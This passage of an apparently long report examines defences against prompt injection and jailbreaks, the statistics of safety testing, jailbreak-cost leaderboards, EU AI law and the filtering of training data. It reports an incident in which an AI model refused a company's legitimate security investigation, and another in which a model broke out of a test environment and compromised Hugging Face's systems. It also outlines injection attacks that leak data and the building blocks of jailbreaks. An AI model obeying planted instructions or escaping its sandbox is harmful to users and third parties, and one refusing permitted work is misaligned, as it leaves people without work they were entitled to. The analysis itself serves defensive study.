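| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Only the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 under Progent was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. That increase is hard to interpret because a spending limit had cut short many of this model's runs in the main benchmark, which made the model look safer than it was. Progent also reduced task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it.

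Meta-SecAlign, a set of Llama models with extra training to resist prompt injection, did better. The training reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% on the model with 8 billion parameters, and from 29.6% to 7.8% on the one with 70 billion.

Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own shell versions of CaMeL and Progent. Their CaMeL-style defence checked commands against a policy based on the user's request, but the main model still read the untrusted text. It had no quarantined model and no interpreter running a plan, so the test left out the separation that prevents an injection from adding steps in the original CaMeL.

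Simple rules also work poorly for shell commands. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that policies become brittle when they apply to actions at too low a level, such as individual browser clicks. Some INFUSE attacks involve requests for ordinary-looking edits, such as lowering the version number in a project file. A rule that lets the agent edit the file for its real task may also allow this edit.

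The scoring may also put outer safeguards at a disadvantage. An automated judge reads the agent's reasoning and commands, and counts the agent as compromised if it follows the planted instruction even partially. Training reduces attempts to follow such instructions, but a gate only blocks them, so a blocked attempt to send the salary file can still count as a successful attack.

The INFUSE attacks were not adapted to the trained defence, Meta-SecAlign. In the work by Nasr and colleagues, adapted attacks beat it 96% of the time. INFUSE is weak evidence against CaMeL as designed, but its results suggest that adding a rule checker to a shell agent may not give developers the protection reported on AgentDojo.

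### Removing the capability

A simpler approach is to take away the tools an attacker would need. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced such a setting for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. Otherwise, an agent could leak data by requesting a page on an attacker's site with the data written into the address. The setting also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, and stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web.

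If Ana uploads the printing company's email and the salary file to ChatGPT in this mode, the planted line can still distort the summary. But however persuasive the line is, ChatGPT cannot send the salaries to the attacker through live browsing, because the system itself blocks that route.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that, even with the setting on, data could still leak through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. In workspaces that an organisation manages, administrators decide which apps remain available. OpenAI advises them not to enable actions whose effects an attacker might see, even in trusted apps. The setting also doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI considers Lockdown Mode unnecessary for most users, who would lose useful features.

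### Asking the user

When the rules don't settle whether to allow an action, these systems often ask the user. CaMeL might ask Ana whether to send the price list to an unfamiliar address, and Progent might ask whether to allow a new tool. This works if she reads each question carefully, but people who see many such prompts tend to approve them automatically, a problem called confirmation fatigue. The CaMeL paper lists this problem among the system's limitations. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a fraudulent email while tired from jet lag.

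Frequent harmless approval prompts make a rare dangerous one easy to miss. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of rule changes needed approval. At that rate, if Ana's agent proposed 500 changes a week, she would see 30 prompts. If one prompt in a thousand came from an attack, she would approve legitimate requests for about eight months before seeing one. The attacker can also make the request look plausible, for example by using an address that resembles the printing company's.

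Designers can reduce the number of prompts by approving routine changes in advance or by automatically refusing all requests to expand permissions. Automatic refusal gave Progent its best security among the settings without human review, but some legitimate tasks need permissions that the agent can't identify until it has started. If Ana asks the agent to do whatever Ben's email lists, the initial rules can let it read the email but can't specify the other tools it will need. Someone then has to approve the additional permissions, or the task stops.

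## How much assurance can testing give?

Testers can send a system thousands of harmful requests and find that it refuses every one. This result puts an upper limit on the failure probability, but only for requests like those in the test.

### The rule of three

Suppose each test fails with probability p and the tests are independent. All n tests then come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a clean run unlikely, so testers can reject any p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

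(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound on p of 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If p were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would have no failures. The true value may be far lower, or zero.

| Upper bound on p | Clean tests needed | Failures per million requests the bound still allows |
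|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 10 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 1 |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 0.001 |

The lower rows are impractical for most testers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

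Counting repeated requests can overstate n. Sending 100 requests 30 times each also makes 3,000 tests, but if each request either always fails or never does, the repeats add no information, and the bound for new requests is 3/100, or 3%. If the judge misses a quarter of the failures, the bound grows from 3/n to 4/n. The rule also applies only to fresh requests, because if developers retrain a model on the requests it failed and then rerun the same list, a clean result mainly shows that they fixed that list.

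### Why the bound does not cover an attacker

The p in the rule is the average failure probability across the source of the test requests. If one wording in 100,000 always gets a harmful answer and the others never do, p is 0.001%. In that case, 3,000 random tests will miss the bad wording 97% of the time, and the resulting bound of 0.1% is correct. But an attacker who finds that wording succeeds every time. More random tests would lower the bound without changing the attacker's chances, unless one of them happened to hit that wording.

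Testers can instead search for the worst case themselves, for example by hiring people to attack the system. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that such a search reveals where and how a model fails, but not how probable such failures are among prompts from a stated source. A search that finds no failures is even harder to interpret. No formula turns that result into a bound, because the next attacker may use a method the testers did not try. For instance, a bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, but outside experts later found some.

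### Forecasting failures from near misses

A company that has tested only a thousand requests may also want to know how bad the worst of a million will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from near misses. For each test request, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This shows how close the model was to complying, which can't be seen from a single refusal.

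They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for the highest scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score that one request in n should exceed:

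ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Suppose that among 1,000 test requests, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. Going from one request in 100 to one in 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If the scores follow a straight line, each further tenfold step shrinks the exponent by a third of its current size.

| Invented example: how rare the request is | Its chance of getting a harmful answer |
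|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1 in a million | 6.5% (forecast) |

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000. In 34% of cases it was too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

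These forecasts assume that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, and that nobody adapts to the model's refusals. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for a billion requests would mean running a billion requests.

### Later tests of the forecasts

For most of the 2025 results, Jones and colleagues calculated the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because counting harmful answers directly takes many samples. This calculation ignores every other way of giving the same instructions. Angell and colleagues found a way to count all harmful answers with fewer samples. They alter a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration.

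Suppose the original model gives a certain kind of harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts and the altered one gives it once in ten. About 100 of 1,000 answers from the altered model will be harmful. Each harmful answer is 10,000 times likelier under the altered model, so it counts as 0.0001 of a failure. The estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the original model's rate. In the researchers' tests, this method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. It requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester usually can't use it on a commercial model.

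Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict the worst request in a held-back set, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test, because the held-back set was only a little more than twice the size of the first. They had also split a collection of paraphrases at random, so wordings of the same request could appear in both sets.

The 2025 method did worse on a harder test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to prompts that real users had written and that a public collection marks as toxic. They forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

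They trace such errors to two assumptions, that the line stays straight far beyond the test data and that the test contains every kind of request that will matter later. Suppose one prompt in 100 million gets a model to comply. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about 100. If these prompts also differ in kind from the rest, near misses among ordinary prompts carry no information about them. This may explain why the method did better in 2025, when a single model wrote all the questions from similar instructions, so they varied less than real users' requests.

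Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast, by fine-tuning it so that its riskiest responses fall on the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of what people care about, and recommend checking the result with measurements not used in training. For now, forecasts of this kind are useful for estimating harm from ordinary traffic, with a generous margin, but are of little use for estimating harm from a determined attacker.

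### What a jailbreak costs

Testers can measure how much work an adversary needs to succeed, though they can't put a probability on that success. The research nonprofit FAR.AI did this in July 2026 for four leading models, attacking them through the same interfaces that customers use, so the results cover each company's filters as well as its model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

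They gathered 67 building blocks, such as role-play, false claims of authority and text encodings, which combine into more than 100 million possible jailbreaks. They tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced attacker had put together by hand. To save money, they first tested each combination on eight requests per field and dropped it if it failed on more than half. The remaining combinations were tested on 24 new requests, and those that passed again were tested on the full set of 72.

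| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000, if one exists | Over $14,000, if one exists |

A refusal test without jailbreaks would have missed most of this difference. In chemistry and explosives, the two fields where the researchers discuss such testing, every model refused almost every plain request.

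The $14,000 figure is based on the rule of three. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, at most about 0.3% of such combinations work, so someone picking at random would need at least 333 tries on average. FAR.AI multiplies a bound of this kind by the cost of each try, so the result depends on how many combinations were tested. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro get the same floor of $14,200 in biology, where none of the combinations tested was universal for them either. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least this much. That claim is too strong, because the calculation bounds the average cost, and an attacker searching at random has roughly a 10% chance of success after spending a tenth of the average.

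The low figures are also less exact than they look. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber field alone. The full report gives $206 for the same model and field under a stricter calculation, which discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. The models rank in the same order under every setting the researchers tried. Both figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

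The automated judge also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that people identified in a sample, so the true counts are probably higher. Nobody checked whether the answers were accurate enough to help a weapon builder. Most importantly, FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, because they cost too much to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues note that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust systems, so the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't show that either model would withstand them.

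### A floor for safeguards

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. To meet the standard, a model needs reasonable, current safeguards that stop any known or easily found jailbreak of the tested kinds from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI recommends several methods, including separate filters on prompts and answers, probes on the model's activations, and monitoring of its written reasoning.

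Failing the standard shows that an attacker can get past a model's safeguards with techniques that other companies already block, but FAR.AI stresses that a model that passes is not necessarily secure. The standard is therefore a sensible condition for a government contract, which is one of the uses FAR.AI suggests, but a poor basis for deciding that a very capable model is safe to release.

Newer models have appeared since July, and other tests rank them differently. The *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5, a security vendor, measure resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections. They place Grok 4.7 third and Claude Fable 5.1 seventh, with scores about a point apart. Grok's safeguards may have improved since version 4.5, but the two organisations also use different attacks and scoring, which could also explain why their rankings differ.

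### From ten minutes to seven hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, covers two years of work on more than 30 advanced systems. The institute's attackers found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. The institute defines this as an attack that works across a range of malicious requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. It measures the attackers' effort in expert hours.

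However, the effort needed to break the systems had grown. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

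This comparison covers two systems in one of the best-defended fields, so it does not show that safeguards in general became 40 times stronger. The institute found much less progress in other fields and for some companies, and some recent systems could still be broken with basic jailbreaks. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies attributes the gains to engineering effort rather than to more intelligent models.

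The institute's results and FAR.AI's zeros are compatible. The institute's experts could spend hours inventing an attack for one system, while FAR.AI ran the same fixed set of attacks against every system. The institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It would be rash to conclude from FAR.AI's test that these two models are exceptions to the pattern.

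Seven hours is a long time for a curious teenager to spend on an attack, but not for a criminal group or a state. The first attacker also does most of the work. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes until the company repairs the gap, so the time to a repair matters as well as the time to a first break. A jailbreak that takes the same number of hours also now gives an attacker access to a more dangerous model. In December 2025 the institute wrote that models still struggled with its cyber ranges, simulated networks that an attacker has to break into over many steps. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that, a year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models beat the hardest range the institute had built.

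### What a proof covers

The evidence for a structural safeguard is of a different kind. Take the payment software that rejects transfers above 500 dollars. The property to prove is

for every request r: if the software carries out r, then amount(r) ≤ 500

A proof about a program is based on its code. It might show, for example, that only one instruction sends money and that the program reaches it only after comparing the amount with 500. The proof doesn't depend on how likely any request is, so it holds even for the one the cleverest attacker would choose. Random tests can't establish this for a trained refusal, however many it passes.

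The proof's guarantee still depends on the specification, the code and the assumed threats. The specification is the property being proved, and it may not match what people want. For example, a hundred transfers of 499 dollars satisfy the specification above, so even a sound proof would not enforce a cap on the company's daily losses.

The running code may also differ from the code in the proof. Suppose the check reads "499.999" as slightly less than 500, while the bank's software follows the German convention, in which a full stop separates thousands, and pays out 499,999. Each program works as its author intended, and a proof about the check alone would not reveal the problem. Engineers can extend the proof to the bank's software, but they still have to trust something, such as the operating system or the processor.

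A proof also covers only the threats it assumes. It might assume that an attacker controls every word the model reads but cannot edit the payment rules, steal an administrator's password or reach another tool that moves money. An attacker who can do any of these doesn't have to defeat the check. Similarly, a proof that data never enters a model's context doesn't protect the data if an employee emails the file to a stranger.

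Tests of structural safeguards should also be interpreted differently. None of the 50 or so isolated programs in Sargsyan's experiment opened the hidden file. By the rule of three alone, up to 6% of such programs might still succeed. The result is much more convincing than that because the file did not exist where the programs ran, so a better program would have had nothing to open. The runs mainly tested whether the researcher had set up the isolation correctly.

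Simple code also lets testers pick a few cases that represent the rest. If a program treats every amount above 500 alike, testers can cover most of what can go wrong by trying 499.99, 500, 500.01 and some oddly formatted numbers. A language model isn't certain to treat any group of inputs alike, so handling one request correctly doesn't guarantee that it will handle a similar one correctly.

For dangers that nobody can define as precisely as a payment limit, developers still have to rely on sampling, forecasts and paid attackers.

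Proofs and tests both go out of date. A new version of a model needs new tests, because it may fail on different inputs. A proof about the payment software still holds when the model changes, because it doesn't depend on what the model requests. But if someone later gives the agent a tool for buying gift cards, the proof's assumption that the agent has no other way to move money becomes false, and the proof no longer shows that the account is protected.

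## Which deployments need more than refusal?

A website that suggests recipes doesn't need the safeguards of a bank. To decide how much protection a use deserves, a company can start with the expected harm over a year:

expected harm = n × p × h

Here n is the number of improper attempts, p is the failure probability, and h is the average harm per failure. An added safeguard is worthwhile if the reduction in expected harm outweighs the safeguard's drawbacks, including the legitimate requests it blocks.

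| Invented example, per year | Attempts (n) | Failure probability (p) | Harm per failure (h) | Expected harm | Harm if every attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe assistant | 2,000 | 2% | $5 | $200 | $10,000 |
| Customer-service agent that issues refunds | 10,000 | 2% | $60 | $12,000 | $600,000 |
| General model with advanced cyber skills | 10,000 | 0.1% | $1 million | $10 million | $10 billion |

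The last column matters because p can rise suddenly. Suppose, as a guess, that there is a 1% chance that someone publishes a jailbreak this year that works every time. The expected harm from the cyber model is then 0.99 × $10 million + 0.01 × $10 billion, or about $110 million. Even if better training cut the ordinary failure probability to zero, $100 million of expected harm would remain.

An average also doesn't show whether losses can be recovered. A shop can make up for a bad month with a good one, but nothing can make up for deaths in a hospital whose computers have stopped working. When the harm could be very large or irreversible, the company needs a limit that holds even if the model complies with every request, such as a cap on the number of attempts or on the harm each attempt can do.

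### The rule applied to three products

The recipe assistant writes text, has no tools and sees no private data. Most of its failures are rude poems or bad advice that anyone could find with a search engine, and the $5 cost of each one is mostly staff time spent on complaints. A filter costing $3,000 a year would prevent at most $200 of expected harm, and it might block cooks who ask about knives. Even if every attempt to get past its refusals succeeded, the company would lose $10,000, so refusal alone is reasonable.

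This conclusion depends on the underlying model. If the recipe assistant uses a model with advanced cyber skills, a visitor can ask it for a working exploit, and a failure to refuse is then as harmful as it would be if the visitor had used the cyber model directly. The developer's filters therefore have to cover requests from every customer's product, however harmless the product looks.

The refund agent's expected loss of $12,000 is modest, but customers would share a wording that works, and the number of attempts would rise. Ordinary software can prevent most of this. It can restrict refunds to the original card, cap them at the purchase price, and hold them until the warehouse has scanned the returned goods. A persuasive customer may still get the model to promise a refund, but the payment will not go through.

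Lost parcels produce no scan, so the shop could let the agent refund them from a budget of $500 a day and send any claims beyond that to a person. The agent's refunds could then cost the shop at most $182,500 a year, even if the agent approves every claim. Training is still useful, because customers will be angry if the agent promises refunds that the software blocks.

For the cyber model, nobody can write a rule that recognises a harmful request for an exploit, because defenders send the same words. A filter that misses 10% of the requests that get past refusal would cut the ordinary expected harm from $10 million to $1 million, which justifies a very expensive filter. But it would not help against a jailbreak that gets past both refusal and the filter.

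A developer that doesn't want to depend on a small failure probability needs blunter limits, such as giving the unfiltered model only to vetted organisations, as Anthropic does with Mythos, or not offering it at all. Vetting can fail, but an attacker can't defeat it by rewording a prompt. Anthropic's public Fable models still depend largely on filters, so the company has accepted some probability of serious harm in return for wide use.

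### Cost, monitoring and control

Added layers cost money, although computing is often the smaller part of the expense. The refund rules need hardly any computing, but someone has to write them, test them and update them when the shop's returns policy changes. Agent designs such as CaMeL are more expensive because the agent has to be rebuilt, and they also leave more tasks unfinished.

Monitoring reduces privacy. If the recipe company stored a month of chats to catch repeated attempts, it would have records of its visitors' illnesses, religions and pregnancies, and a leak could do far more damage than the $200 of harm the company was trying to prevent. The refund rules avoid this problem because the software checks an order number and an amount without reading the conversation.

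The objection about control is harder to answer. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, argues that organisations should control the safeguards around their own models. It cites an incident in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for the test. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, its usual cloud model refused the request. Switching to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, delayed the company's response. Most organisations don't have the expertise to make that switch during a crisis.

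Talos recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse legitimate work. A team could then run its own model, rent computing from a provider that adds no refusals, or share a model with others in its industry. It could also use a gateway that automatically sends refused requests to a less restricted model. The first model's refusal then no longer blocks the request, so all the protection has to come from the organisation's own controls, which Talos does want it to have.

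Cisco sells security products to the teams Talos is addressing, so it has a commercial reason to stress how refusals hinder their work. The Hugging Face case is still a real example of this problem, and Cloudflare similarly had a model refuse legitimate security work.

But an organisation's own controls protect it from its model's mistakes without protecting anyone else from the organisation. A criminal group will switch off any safeguards it controls, and the hospital it attacks will be harmed. Even an honest company will protect outsiders too little if it counts only its own losses in h. So someone other than the customer has to control the safeguards that protect third parties.

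Talos replies, in effect, that criminals can already choose models that don't refuse. This is a strong point wherever a downloadable model is as capable as the best commercial one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites estimates that downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by six to twelve months. During that time, a vendor's safeguards can keep new abilities from most criminals, giving defenders time to repair their systems. Even defenders with vetted access depend on the vendor, as Mythos users learned when Anthropic shut the model off in June, so a security team is wise to keep a fallback model.

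### Who can add which safeguard

The developer, the company that builds a product on the model, and the organisation that uses the product each control different parts of the system:

| | What it can add | What it usually cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Trained refusal, filters and probes, limits on accounts, vetted access | Know a shop's refund policy or which patient has signed in |
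| Company building on the model | Permission checks, limits on tools and payments, separation of private data | Read the model's activations or see attacks on other companies |
| User's organisation | Rules on who has an account, which apps to connect, what staff may upload and which actions need approval | Inspect or change most of the software |

A general filter can't replace the other two. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, of the AI governance vendor Luminos.AI, make this case in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*. They point out that a chatbot can give plausible but wrong financial advice, or treat a protected group worse, without using a word that a filter would catch. They recommend testing how the system behaves in ordinary use, because most conversations are not the unusual cases that attack tests cover. Luminos.AI benefits from this advice, but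 the advice follows from the way filters work.

Companies also need information from each other. The shop can't choose a sensible refund budget if the developer never discloses how often planted instructions succeed against the model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, addresses this for cases where one company turns another's AI system into one the EU classes as high-risk. The original supplier must then disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and provide access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

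### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. The recipe assistant and the refund agent would not normally count as high-risk. According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lives. They must also resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make the model err.

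The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness, but it sets no maximum failure probability and does not specify whether a system needs safeguards outside the model. A company relying on trained refusal alone would have to argue that this is appropriate to the risk, which would be difficult if the same request gets different answers on different days. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both this provision and Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models.

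Article 15 does not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

The duties in Article 55 are already enforceable. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, describes one way to meet them. Its drafters expected it to concern only about 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign must use safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. Examples include refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, cleaning the training data, and opening access in stages, but companies don't have to use all of them.

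The code has a firmer rule about release. A company may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. This resembles the rule for very large harms above, except that the company makes the first judgment about its own model.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to check these judgments. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for the most capable models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports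 that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents.

Since 2 December 2026, a narrower rule has banned AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards to "reliably prevent" this. The regulation's introduction lists refusal training as one possible safeguard, alongside filters, data cleaning and usage restrictions. It accepts current best measures that demonstrably prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The EU has therefore accepted a statistical standard even for material it bans outright. One lapse in a million attempts may not count as a reproducible outcome, though courts have yet to interpret the phrase.

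### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the provider's filters and limits. They can also remove its refusals by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. A developer estimating the harm that strangers might do with an open-weight model should therefore set p close to 1.

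Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, explain why users' limited skill offers little protection. One professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and republish it for ordinary users to download. The developer can't recall the copies or force anyone to install a corrected version.

The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. It recommends that developers treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a model they keep on their own servers. Before releasing an open-weight model, they should fine-tune it for harmful purposes to find out what an attacker could get from it, and compare the result with what people can already do using other tools. Releasing the model adds little risk if it gives attackers no more help than those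 tools do.

Developers can also release a model gradually. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then offered access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until then, it could still withdraw the model. Z.AI has an interest in a framework that permits open releases, but the framework also recommends suspending a release when a model crosses specified limits.

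Downloading a model also has safety advantages. A clinic that runs one on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' messages to an outside company, and researchers can examine the model directly. The clinic or the shop can also add its own permission checks and payment limits. These work as well as they would with a commercial model because they don't depend on the model's refusals. They protect the clinic and its patients, but they don't restrict a stranger who runs the same model at home.

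### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

The developer of an open-weight model needs safeguards that still work after people download it. One is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model during training, since a user can't restore knowledge the model never had just by removing its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without texts related to biological weapons.

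The researchers first had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents. Software then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. In the strictest version, they removed all such documents, about 8.4% of those in the main training phase. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the final training phase and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

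The models then answered biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. When the researchers measured the probability a model assigned to each possible answer without showing it the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because such questions often contain clues. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

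O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. Safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps, and one soon stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopaedia articles.

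The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and someone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power, because the stand-in dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. It is unknown how much genuinely dangerous text an attacker would need.

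Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing knowledge in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts and included the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology. An agent with a search tool could find such texts itself. Additional training that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics stopped the models from using the abstracts, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied texts. A person who has the right document gains less from the model because they could read it themselves.

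As with private records, the protection is only as complete as the filter. The experiments also used small models and questions about facts, so they don't show how a much more capable model would behave. Filtering seems to work better for removing precise knowledge than for changing general behaviour. In other experiments that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, removing toxic text from the training data did not reliably stop models from producing it.

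Researchers have since tried to make it harder to restore dangerous knowledge to a model through fine-tuning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical texts from the main training data and, at intervals during training, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting such texts. With a model of 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model as they needed when the data had only been filtered. This is a large gain, but the model is far smaller than those governments worry about.

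Some developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering the training data. Evo 2, which models genomes, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers had not tested how well this protection withstands fine-tuning in biological models.

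Filtering can also help with models that stay on a company's servers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests offering the public a filtered version and giving trusted users a fully capable one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper option: everyone uses the same filtered model, but only trusted users can connect it to a database of the missing knowledge. Their failed test is useful here because it showed that the model can work with the texts once the software supplies them. A jailbreak could not retrieve facts from the database if the attacker's account had no access to it.

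This approach is less promising for the cyber model. A developer could leave out collections of known exploits, but removing enough text to prevent the model from discovering new ones would probably also make it bad at programming.
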